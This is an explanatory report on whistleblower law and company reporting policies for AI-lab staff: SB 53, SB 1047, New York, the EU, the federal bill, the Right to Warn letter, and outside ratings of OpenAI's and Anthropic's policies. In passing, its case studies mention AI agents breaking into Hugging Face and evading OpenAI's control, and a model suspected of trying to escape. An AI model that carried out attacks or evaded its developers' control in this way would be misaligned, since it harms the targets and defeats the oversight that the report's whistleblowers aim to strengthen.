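SB 53 allows covered employees to use the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an older section of the Labor Code requires the attorney general to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review of the call, as must any agency that receives the case. LawAI's criticism that SB 53 does not require outside recipients to keep reports confidential therefore does not fully apply to the hotline, but it still applies to later stages of an investigation and to reports made in other ways.

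### The anonymous internal channel

Every large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 internally and anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response, so the system must let it communicate with anonymous reporters. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing.

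OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for reviewing an AI Safety Concern. SB 53 would help with this weakness by requiring the company to update the employee at least monthly if the concern amounts to a catastrophic danger. But the Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and a company could release the model before the first update is due. LawAI adds that the Act does not define a "reasonable" process. It would not clearly prevent a company from having its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, run the reporting channel. It also doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

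An employee may use the anonymous channel that the law requires her employer to provide if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose a researcher sincerely but unreasonably concludes from one strange output that a model is trying to escape, and reports this through the channel. If her manager works out who she is and dismisses her, she has no claim under section 1107.1. The lower standard for using the channel sensibly invites early warnings, and LawAI considers even reasonable cause a standard that favors whistleblowers. Still, an employee would hardly expect to be unprotected when she reports through a channel required by law.

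### Suing for retaliation

An employee who sues under section 1107.1 must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her, though it need not have been the only one. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if she had never reported. This would be difficult for a company whose manager began to document poor performance only after the report. The rule is especially useful to AI employees because the company holds most of the evidence about a dismissal.

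A covered employee who sues can also ask the court for a temporary order before it decides the case. The court must consider whether the company's action would frighten other covered employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An order restoring her job would give her an income while the case continued. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million does not apply to retaliation. The state can still fine a company only up to $10,000 for that, under the Labor Code. Damages in a lawsuit could be far larger because frontier developers pay high salaries, but the employee has to bring the case herself and be willing to oppose a wealthy employer in public.

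### Three cases

In the earlier example, the evaluator's company releases a model that can guide untrained people through an attack on a hospital's computers. She is almost certainly a covered employee, and such an attack could kill more than 50 patients. But SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a person would be directing the attack. It covers expert-level help only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Section 1107.1 therefore does not protect her warning. She would need to report a violation, such as the company releasing the model without safeguards that its framework had committed it to install first.

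Suppose a model gives expert-level help in making a dangerous virus. The company has followed its framework, described the results accurately and decided to accept the risk. A biosecurity evaluator on its staff, an engineer who maintains its billing system and a contractor hired to test the model all see the results, and each tells the attorney general. SB 53 protects the evaluator, who is responsible for this kind of risk. The billing engineer probably isn't a covered employee and has no violation to report, so neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects him. The same is true of the contractor, even though she may have produced the results.

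An OpenAI safety researcher who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have a closer case. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control, so she could satisfy that part of the definition. She would also need reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company would not usually cause that much harm. She could argue that many other companies depend on Hugging Face, and that agents able to break into it might do far more damage elsewhere. A court could reasonably decide either way, so she could not be sure of protection before reporting.

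### The late amendments

The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections in September 2025, shortly before it passed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 therefore does not protect third parties such as red-teamers and auditors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a report for the San Francisco Public Press, also criticized late changes that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

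The committee explained that the bill had been narrowed to address its opponents' concerns. Other amendments removed the independent audits that would have been required from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom had vetoed the previous year's bill, so the sponsors had good reason to compromise. That may explain why contractors were removed, but it does not justify leaving out people who do much of the testing. Including them would not have put the developer's secrets at greater risk, because contractors would have reported to the same officials as employees.

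An evaluator employed by an outside testing firm might still be able to bring a claim against that firm under section 1102.5 if it dismissed her for reporting a violation. But SB 53 does not stop the AI company from ending its contract with the firm, and losing that contract may matter more to a small business with a few large clients.

The business groups argued that AI employees needed no special protection. They cited a section of the Labor Code on unsafe working conditions and claimed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial dangers to public safety. But the Labor Code section concerns hazards at work, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of fraud and breaches of SEC rules, so neither removes the need for special protection. The bill's sponsors, who included the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project, made the stronger argument when they warned that company contracts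 might keep AI staff from reporting a serious public danger.

### What SB 1047 would have protected

The vetoed SB 1047 would have protected more people than SB 53 does. In addition to staff, it would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical harm. SB 53 uses nearly the same words to limit which staff members it protects. Under SB 1047, employees could have reported to the state Labor Commissioner as well as the attorney general.

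### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties on frontier developers similar to those in SB 53. While the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as protecting employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation. But the enacted law appears to contain no whistleblower section.

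The omission matters less than it would in California because New York already has a broad general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law. It covers contractors and former employees, and it protects reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. Whistleblowers generally have to make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. The billing engineer and the contractor in the virus case would both have a good claim if they worked in New York.

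Illinois too has passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. Employees there can also rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of serious and widespread harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A dangerous release may therefore itself break the law. Employees in any job can then report it as a breach, and the harm does not have to meet a casualty threshold.

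The Directive also protects contractors, former employees, and relatives who might suffer at work because of a whistleblower's report. LawAI considers protecting relatives important in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. SB 53 does not protect a researcher whose husband loses his job at the same company because of her report. Unlike SB 53, the Directive also protects some disclosures to the press, as OpenAI's European appendix reflects.

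Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, has accepted anonymous reports through an encrypted online tool. An engineer in San Francisco could use it to report a model sold in Europe, but she would struggle to enforce European protection if her employer fired her in California.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill most of SB 53's gaps. Senator Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the country. According to Legal 500, they could report violations of federal law in the development or use of AI, and security weaknesses that might let foreigners or thieves acquire AI technology. They could also report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific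 danger to the public.

The evaluator in the hospital case and all three people in the virus case could therefore report their concerns without finding a violation. Each would need a reasonable belief but would not have to estimate the casualties. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager. An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill offers no financial award for reporting and, like SB 53, does not protect reports to the press.

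The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and 22 organizations wrote to the committee's chairman in support of it, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a recorded vote but that any one senator can block by objecting. The attempt failed, and as of December 2026 no later vote is publicly known. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

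Congress might instead weaken the California law without replacing its protection for whistleblowers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would impose national duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. It would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Representative Trahan, who helped write the package it came from. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

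Protection for reporting a broken safety plan might survive this change. Section 1102.5 is a general employment law that covers violations of federal statutes, so it could protect a Californian employee who reports a breach of a new federal duty. Protection for reporting dangers that break no law is more vulnerable because it exists only in SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. Covered employees could lose that protection unless Congress preserved section 1107.1 or passed a bill like Grassley's.

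## How far the letter's demands were adopted, and whether the letter was the cause

The Right to Warn letter asked AI companies for four commitments in June 2024. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have published reporting policies and California has passed SB 53, each of which gives employees some of what the letter asked for. Two demands have made almost no progress: a channel to an independent outside organization, and a right to publish confidential evidence when other routes have failed. It is harder to tell whether the letter caused the changes, because some came before it and most of the rest followed a scandal, a complaint or a new law.

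### The demands compared

The table splits the demand for an anonymous process into three rows, one for each recipient the signatories named. The company columns also include promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made outside their reporting policies, such as OpenAI's 2024 release of former staff from non-disparagement agreements.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract forbids criticism over risk, and critics keep their vested equity | In part: OpenAI dropped its terms but kept mutual agreements | In part: new agreements must allow safety criticism, but there is no specific promise about equity | In part: contracts cannot block protected reports but can still forbid public criticism |
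| An anonymous process reaches the board | In part: there is a hotline, but Compliance decides which safety concerns go to directors | In part: the board hears about all reports, but they concern only the RSP | In part: directors see reports every quarter, but only covered employees have a right to the channel |
| An anonymous process reaches regulators | In part: staff may contact any authority but must do so themselves | In part: staff may report possible violations of law | In part: the attorney general has a hotline, but only covered employees may report lawful dangers with protection |
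| An anonymous process reaches an independent expert organization | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Employees may raise concerns openly, including in public, if they protect trade secrets | In part: internally and to government, but leaks count as Misconduct | In part: public criticism is allowed, but without confidential information | In part: only to government and inside the company |
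| No retaliation for publishing confidential evidence after other processes fail | Not at all, except where EU law applies | Not at all | Not at all |

No entry reads "in full", partly because the signatories set a high standard. They wanted the anonymous process to serve former employees too, but SB 53 does not mention them and OpenAI's policy leaves them out of its general definition. A former Anthropic employee can probably still file a report, since an employee has described the company's reporting link as open to anyone who has it. The signatories also wanted employees to be able to verify their anonymity, and none of the three offers a way to do that.

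The demand for an independent organization has not been met. Kokotajlo was still calling for one in August 2024, when he told The Markup that the organization should have the expertise to judge whether a concern was justified. "Sometimes the people who are worried will turn out to be wrong," he said.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 came closer to this than the final law. It would have protected outside firms that a developer hired to assess catastrophic risk, and their employees, from contracts that stopped them reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These firms would not have been independent in the way Saunders wanted, because the developer would still have chosen and paid them. The legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections two months later.

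The AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI) *Some Thoughts on SB 53* proposed that the bill also protect employees who go public when the authorities mishandle a report, when the matter is urgent, or when someone might destroy evidence. It cited the EU Whistleblower Directive and the "right to warn" as precedents. The legislature did not adopt the proposal.

As a compromise, a June 2024 draft of SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed that year, would have let the attorney general publish an employee's complaint, or a summary of it, if this served the public interest. An official would have decided how much confidential information to reveal, which answers the objection that employees would release secrets on their own judgment. SB 53 instead exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law.

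### What happened before the letter

The letter cannot have caused anything that came before it. Anyone who quoted the letter in a later document must have known of it, and shared wording can suggest borrowing. But dates, quotations and shared wording cannot establish what companies and legislators would have done without the letter.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March or April 2024 | OpenAI opens its anonymous hotline |
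| 17 May 2024 | Vox reports on OpenAI's exit agreement |
| By 21 May 2024 | Anthropic announces an anonymous channel for reporting RSP breaches |
| 23 May 2024 | OpenAI releases most former staff from non-disparagement terms |
| 1 June 2024 | Anthropic starts removing such terms from its standard agreements |
| 4 June 2024 | Thirteen current and former employees publish the Right to Warn letter |
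| 18 June 2024 | A California Assembly committee considers SB 1047 and quotes the letter |
| July and August 2024 | The SEC complaint becomes public, and members of Congress write to OpenAI |
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its reporting policy |
| July 2025 | AIWI starts its campaign for companies to publish their policies |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its reporting policy |
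| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 12 January 2026 | OpenAI publishes its broader policy |

Both companies had anonymous channels before the letter. OpenAI's hotline opened in March or April 2024; its own statements differ on the month. Anthropic described its channel in a post about its first months under the RSP, published shortly before the AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May and at least two weeks before the letter. It had "recently implemented" a policy that let employees anonymously report concerns about the RSP's implementation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The channel may also predate the Vox report of 17 May, but "recently" is too vague to confirm this.

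EU law may have done more than any campaign to bring about these channels. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* argued that international standards stricter than California's already applied to most AI companies in other jurisdictions. A company that has to build a channel for its European staff might well offer one to everyone. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly given this as its reason, and large American companies often run hotlines even when EU law doesn't require them.

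The companies had also started to drop non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared. OpenAI released former employees from theirs 12 days earlier, after a week of damaging press coverage, and Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* noted that the company said it had already reversed its policy. Anthropic began changing its standard agreements three days before the letter. The Vox report explains both decisions much better than the letter does.

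The signatories had nevertheless helped bring about some of these earlier events. Kokotajlo gave Vox the terms of the exit agreement and then signed the letter. OpenAI withdrew its threat to take vested equity from people it fired for "cause" shortly before the letter was published, and it may have known that a letter was coming. The letter itself came too late to cause OpenAI's release of former staff, but employees helped bring that about through the Vox report.

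### Why the companies published their policies

The letter's four principles did not include publishing reporting policies. A company could have met all four with a policy that only its current and former staff could read, so OpenAI's publication of its policy in October 2024 and Anthropic's in December 2025 are poor evidence that either company was carrying out the letter's demands. Publication matches AIWI's later campaign much more closely, although OpenAI published its first policy nine months before that campaign began.

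OpenAI most likely published its whistleblowing policy because of the dispute over its NDAs. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the policy came out a few months after whistleblowers alleged that the NDAs required permission to contact regulators. By then, members of Congress had also questioned the company about those agreements.

The content of the 2024 policy supports this explanation. OpenAI stated that it did not prohibit lawful disclosures to government agencies, which answered the SEC complaint. But the policy did not cover concerns about dangers that broke no law or company policy, which was the gap the signatories had complained of. If the letter had been the main reason for the policy, OpenAI would probably have dealt with that gap.

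OpenAI did accept such concerns in January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law gave it a strong reason to rewrite its policy then. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that an employer that gives annual written notice of the new rights must have its employees acknowledge it. OpenAI also mentioned the California attorney general's office in its announcement. But SB 53 does not explain all of the new policy. The law requires a channel only for covered employees to report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act, while OpenAI now accepts reports about any harm to society and takes them from contractors too. The letter may have influenced this broader scope, and so may AIWI, which was preparing an evaluation of the earlier policy.

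Some of OpenAI's later statements use similar wording to its response to the letter. In June 2024 its spokeswoman told the signatories that "rigorous debate is crucial". Two months later a spokesperson gave The Markup a similar sentence when asked about whistleblower protections in SB 1047, and in January 2026 OpenAI opened its announcement by saying it believes that "rigorous debate about AI is essential". The same announcement refers to "employees' rights to make protected disclosures", a phrase OpenAI had used in July 2024 to answer the SEC complaint. The company was evidently still using language from both disputes, but this does not show that either dispute shaped the rules themselves.

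When Anthropic announced its internal reporting channel in May 2024, a reader asked online why it didn't share the details. An Anthropic employee replied that a policy document meant little compared with whether staff used and upheld the policy. The employee added that reviewing internal documents for release would take time and that critics might misread them. The Right to Warn letter appeared soon afterwards, but Anthropic did not publish its policy until 19 months after announcing the channel. Transformer reports that Anthropic criticized SB 1047's whistleblower protections in its letter supporting the bill.

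According to AIWI, Anthropic was the first company to publish its reporting policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. Anthropic had avoided a scandal on OpenAI's scale, but the claim about regulators is doubtful. Newsom had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier, and Anthropic published its compliance framework for the law in the same month as its reporting policy. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to make the reporting policy public, so AIWI's campaign may have influenced the decision to publish it. The timing is not evidence that the previous year's letter did.

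### The letter in California's legislation

The clearest evidence of the letter's influence is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing two weeks after the letter. It begins with the letter's first three paragraphs. The analysis dates the letter to 2 June and attributes it only to OpenAI employees, but returns later in its synopsis to the letter's warning about "human extinction".

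The quoted paragraphs concern the dangers of AI and the companies' incentives to avoid oversight. The analysis used them to argue for stronger duties on developers and did not quote the letter's passage on whistleblower law. However, it also records that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had agreed to work with another Assembly committee on "expanding whistleblower protections".

Later changes to the bill matched the signatories' complaint that existing protections "focus on illegal activity". The June text let employees tell the attorney general that a developer was failing to comply with the bill. By August, they could also report any AI model capable of causing critical harm and take reports to the Labor Commissioner, and the bill covered contractors. The Markup connected this expansion with the letter's complaint.

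The June text already prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an employee who reported such a release would have been reporting a violation. The expansion therefore mattered mainly for dangers outside that ban, such as those from models too small for the bill to cover.

Legislators also had reasons to act besides the letter. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told The Markup that she helped add the protections because insiders felt muzzled by punitive NDAs. She could have learned that from Vox, from the letter or from insiders directly. Google employees had already called for whistleblower protections in 2021, after the company fired the leaders of its Ethical AI team. That same year, former Instagram employee Ifeoma Ozoma co-sponsored a California bill that gave workers the right to discuss harassment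 and discrimination even if they had signed an NDA.

SB 1047's opponents put up little resistance to its whistleblower provisions. Meta and Google attacked the bill in long letters to legislators but said little about them. The provisions would have burdened the companies less than the testing requirements, so legislators could strengthen the whistleblower protections without provoking much more opposition.

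### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom's veto ended SB 1047, so any lasting effect of the letter on California law has to come through SB 53. The bills share an author and some sponsors, and SB 53 reuses parts of the earlier text. SB 53's sponsors also repeated the signatories' reasoning, arguing in a statement that the California Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced in April 2025 that dangerous behavior in a nearly unregulated industry "might not today be illegal". The committee's analysis does not mention the letter.

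The sponsors gave a different reason for the anonymous internal channel, pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had such processes and saying the bill would "codify what is an emerging industry norm". Here the companies seem to have influenced the law. The law may now influence the companies too, since Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that companies improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously.

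By July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was presenting SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of a panel that Newsom had convened after his veto. The panel published its conclusions on 17 June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). According to Bloomberg Tax's *California AI Panel Calls for More Disclosure From Developers* (2025), the panel urged lawmakers to give developers' employees whistleblower protections. That recommendation probably helped the bill's whistleblower provisions survive, because it came from experts the governor had chosen. But the provisions were already in the bill in March, so they cannot have come from the panel's final report.

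The TIME article *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) more directly links the law's protections to concerns that staff at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised. This is a journalist's interpretation, and it could refer to the dispute over exit agreements as easily as to the letter.

### The case for the letter's influence, and the case against

The case that the letter was the cause rests on the protection for people who report dangers that break no law. The signatories had described the lack of such protection in a single sentence that legislators could act on. A committee quoted them within two weeks, the protections in SB 1047 then expanded in the direction they wanted, and SB 53 kept the idea after SB 1047 was vetoed. Two of the signatories, Saunders and Kokotajlo, also lobbied for SB 1047. If this account is right, the letter influenced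 legislators more than the companies to which its demands were addressed.

Almost everything the signatories obtained also had another source of support. The press had exposed the exit agreements, lawyers had challenged OpenAI's restrictions on contacting regulators, and European law already required internal reporting channels. Federal law had also long protected government employees who reported dangers that broke no law. Nobody has adopted the demand that depended most on the letter, which was for an independent expert organization. This is what one would expect if the letter had little effect of its own.

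Another possible explanation for the pattern is that companies and legislators accepted only the demands that were easy to meet. An independent organization would need money, expertise and access to confidential evidence, and a right to publish that evidence would expose a company to leaks it could not control. A persuasive letter might have failed to win either of these demands but still helped win the others.

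On this evidence, the letter probably helped widen the protections in SB 1047 and, through them, those in SB 53. There is little sign that it changed either company's policy. Even the conclusion about SB 1047 depends heavily on a short period in the summer of 2024. The bill's drafting records from June to August could test that conclusion, particularly if they showed who proposed letting employees report dangers that were not violations, and whether that person cited the letter, the exit agreements or older whistleblower laws.

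## Outside ratings of the policies and surveys of staff

The Right to Warn signatories did not trust AI companies to judge themselves, and two outside organizations now rate the companies' reporting policies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a series of report cards, the latest of which is the *AI Safety Index* (2026). AIWI has examined the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic in more detail. The two organizations' findings are not fully independent of each other, because AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing and used the institute's data in its own work. Neither organization can watch a company handle a report, so both depend heavily on what the company writes about itself.

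### How the index scores a policy

For the 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Three of the four governance and accountability indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of the policy outsiders can read, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns.

The institute rates a policy's quality on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. It drew them from the EU Whistleblower Directive, the international standard ISO 37002 and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and added some that are specific to AI. One item covers whether investigators can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, and another covers whether the company protects people who report breaches of its safety framework. A company gets 0 on any item for which the institute has no information, so a low score can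 mean that the policy is bad or that the company discloses little about it.

Much of the information comes from a questionnaire. The 2026 version had 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing, and companies answered mostly by choosing from a list. The institute asked companies with unpublished policies why they had not published them, but did not ask for copies. It acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

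A panel of seven outside experts then reads the evidence and gives each company a letter grade for each area. Panelists choose their own weights, so the quality scores do not by themselves determine the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, endorsed the Right to Warn letter, and another, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. These views could affect the letter grades but probably matter less for the quality scores, because most items depend on whether a company has made a particular promise.

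| Company | Quality, November 2025 | Quality, mid-2026 | Policy public in mid-2026 | Governance grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Yes, for RSP breaches only | B |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | No | C- |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Yes | C |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | No | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | No | F |

The other four companies in the 2026 edition, three Chinese developers and the French company Mistral, scored 0.5 or less for quality.

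### Why an unpublished policy scored highest

In November 2025 Google had the best quality score, although outsiders could not read its whistleblowing policy. The score was based partly on Google's public code of conduct and the company's own answers to the questionnaire. OpenAI, which had published its policy a year earlier, scored slightly lower.

In its questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute asked whether each company's policy protects employees who take a concern outside the company when internal channels fail, for example to regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all chose the strongest option, "broadly protected under all listed conditions". OpenAI added that its policy specifically protected disclosures to government agencies, which leaves out journalists. Google said in another answer that its agreements with staff contain clauses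 limiting public disclosure. In the scores the institute published, all three companies still received 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media.

By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both published new policies, and the institute cut their scores on this item, OpenAI's to 5 and Anthropic's to 0. OpenAI's score seems fair, since its policy treats leaks to the media as Misconduct but recognizes some rights to public disclosure in Europe. Google kept its 10, although it had only described its policy and nobody outside the company could check it. Publishing did help Anthropic on another item, where its score for making the policy accessible rose from 0 to 10.

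Google told the institute that it acknowledged reports within seven days, gave an update within 30 and reached an outcome within 90, and that anyone who had filed a report could go to regulators if it missed a deadline. The institute nevertheless gave Google 0 for acknowledging reports and 2 for giving feedback. It published no reasons for individual scores, so it is unclear why it discounted this answer but not the one about public disclosure.

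AIWI cites another evaluation, which covered the whistleblowing systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands and ranked Google among the lowest three. That evaluation compared Google with companies in many industries, whereas the institute compared it only with other AI developers, so both results may be right. Still, Google's first place in November 2025 is weak evidence that its staff had the best protection.

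### What changed in the 2026 scores

OpenAI greatly expanded its policy between the two editions, and its score rose by 0.6. Google's score rose by 0.7, even though it told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous year. Google's marks went from 2 to 8 for confidentiality and from 0 to 8 for protecting the people who handle reports. The institute may have found new public information about Google, but it more likely marked the same evidence differently. If so, a half-point difference between two companies or two years does not mean much.

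The ranking of the top three is equally fragile. The institute averages the items within five categories and then averages the categories, so each of the four AI-specific items counts twice as much as each of the eight on reporting channels. A simple total of the 29 items puts Google first with 171 points out of 290, followed by Anthropic with 170 and OpenAI with 169. Google's result also seems to contain an error. Google received 10 on all four AI-specific items, but the institute shows its average for that category as 9, the same as in November. With an average of 10, Google's overall score would be about 5.8, again ahead of Anthropic's.

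Some scores are hard to reconcile with the policies. The institute cut OpenAI's score on communication between investigators and anonymous reporters from 10 to 0, although OpenAI's hotline still allows it. It also gave OpenAI 0 and Anthropic 10 for protecting reports about AI risk to outside safety bodies and regulators. OpenAI gives its staff broader permission to contact authorities than Anthropic does, so it should have scored at least as high. Even if the institute wanted companies to name specialist bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, that would not explain Anthropic's full marks.

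Meta's score more than doubled. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Meta was the only one of the five American companies not to answer the institute's survey. Meta answered in 2026, and its average for the AI-specific items rose from 0 to 8. Part of this credit may be premature, because Meta received 10 for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework but told the institute that it was still developing a protocol for such reports.

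The low scores are more informative than the ranking of the top companies. In both editions, every company scored 0 for measuring how well its reporting system works and for having an outside body certify it. Every company also scored 0 for checking for retaliation over at least 12 months after an investigation. OpenAI follows up once in some cases, which falls well short of that. These findings depend less on how the policies were marked, because a company that did any of these things would have good reason to mention it.

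The panel gave Google a lower governance grade than OpenAI, even though Google scored higher for quality. Reviewers said that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were not consistent with their policies. They were harshest about Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI

AIWI uses a simpler measure for transparency than for quality. It consists of the two levels from AIWI's publication campaign, plus a Level 0 for companies that disclose little more than the existence of a policy. AIWI has not given any AI company Level 2, which requires a company to publish evidence of how its whistleblowing system performs. The levels depend only on what a company discloses, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation.

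AIWI judged OpenAI's 2024 policy against the EU Whistleblower Directive and best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization. It also checked the policy against OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute. The reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics who led the work on ISO 37002, and Sonya Smallets, an employment lawyer in San Francisco. Two others came from Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the German non-profit that hosts AIWI.

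AIWI praised OpenAI for publishing the policy, covering contractors and offering an anonymous channel. But it identified seven problems that it thought would deter well-informed insiders from reporting safety concerns. The most important was that OpenAI's Legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, controlled the process. AIWI also found no independent oversight and no monitoring of results. OpenAI did not commit to telling reporters what happened to their reports, and did not explain who could learn their names. Employees could not easily tell what would trigger an independent investigation, or whether they could enforce the promise of protection.

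AIWI sent these findings to OpenAI's leadership before publishing them. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy, so AIWI's influence on the new version is uncertain.

In its preliminary assessment of OpenAI's January 2026 policy, AIWI concluded that the company had significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 AIWI considered critical. OpenAI had given its Compliance team a central role, created a separate category for AI safety concerns, and set deadlines for communicating with people who report concerns. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company.

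The count makes the improvement look larger than it was for people with safety concerns. AIWI called the first two of these changes partial solutions, and the deadlines do not cover AI Safety Concerns. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for its deadlines despite this exception.

Besides the lack of an appeal and the doubts about enforceability, AIWI found that OpenAI had not shown that Compliance was independent of Legal, Human Resources and senior executives.

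The policy also left out the monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors and annual notices to employees that SB 53 requires, as well as a separate process for allegations against senior leaders, which AIWI also attributed to the Act. OpenAI has to meet its legal duties whether or not they are in its policy, and AIWI accepted that the company might already do so in practice. The omissions matter because an employee deciding whether to report may know only what is in the policy, and so may not ask for the monthly updates the law entitles her to.

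OpenAI's policy does not limit which employees may use the anonymous channel for SB 53 concerns, and AIWI took this as a sign that OpenAI regards all its employees as covered by the Act. That seems optimistic, because a company can open its hotline to everyone without accepting that everyone has a right to sue under section 1107.1. A court would decide who is covered from the wording of the Act.

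The two raters disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate channel for allegations against executives. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 10 for having one, whereas AIWI found no commitment to a separate process. OpenAI had told the institute that whistleblowers could report to a board member or committee, which may explain the higher score. An employee who wants to report an executive may therefore want to ask, preferably through a lawyer, exactly who would read the report.

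### AIWI's first reading of Anthropic's policy

AIWI has been more cautious about Anthropic. In December 2025 it said Anthropic would become the first AI company to reach Level 2 if the company published the results of the monitoring it had promised. But AIWI postponed a full judgment until it had clarified the policy's legal basis, whom the policy covered and how it related to Anthropic's other policies.

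Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it also has an internal whistleblowing policy, which broadly covers violations of law, company policies and company standards but is still not public. AIWI has published preliminary findings on Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's current one, and has promised in-depth evaluations of both companies' policies using Transparency International's assessment framework.

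### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose

Google's public code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's employees and extended workforce. It lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. When the Future of Life Institute asked in 2025 whether Google had a public whistleblowing policy, Google said yes, pointing to the code and to "several internal policies" on the subject. The institute did not count the code as a public whistleblowing policy and recorded that Google had given no reason for keeping its policy private. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, nevertheless told Fortune that Google's openness about its whistleblower policy was an example of how companies had improved.

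Meta's public code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but Meta does not publish that policy. It does publish a harassment policy and a link to its reporting hotline. In 2026 the institute asked why the main policy was private. Meta replied that all its personnel could read the policy and that the code summarized it, but did not give a reason for keeping it private.

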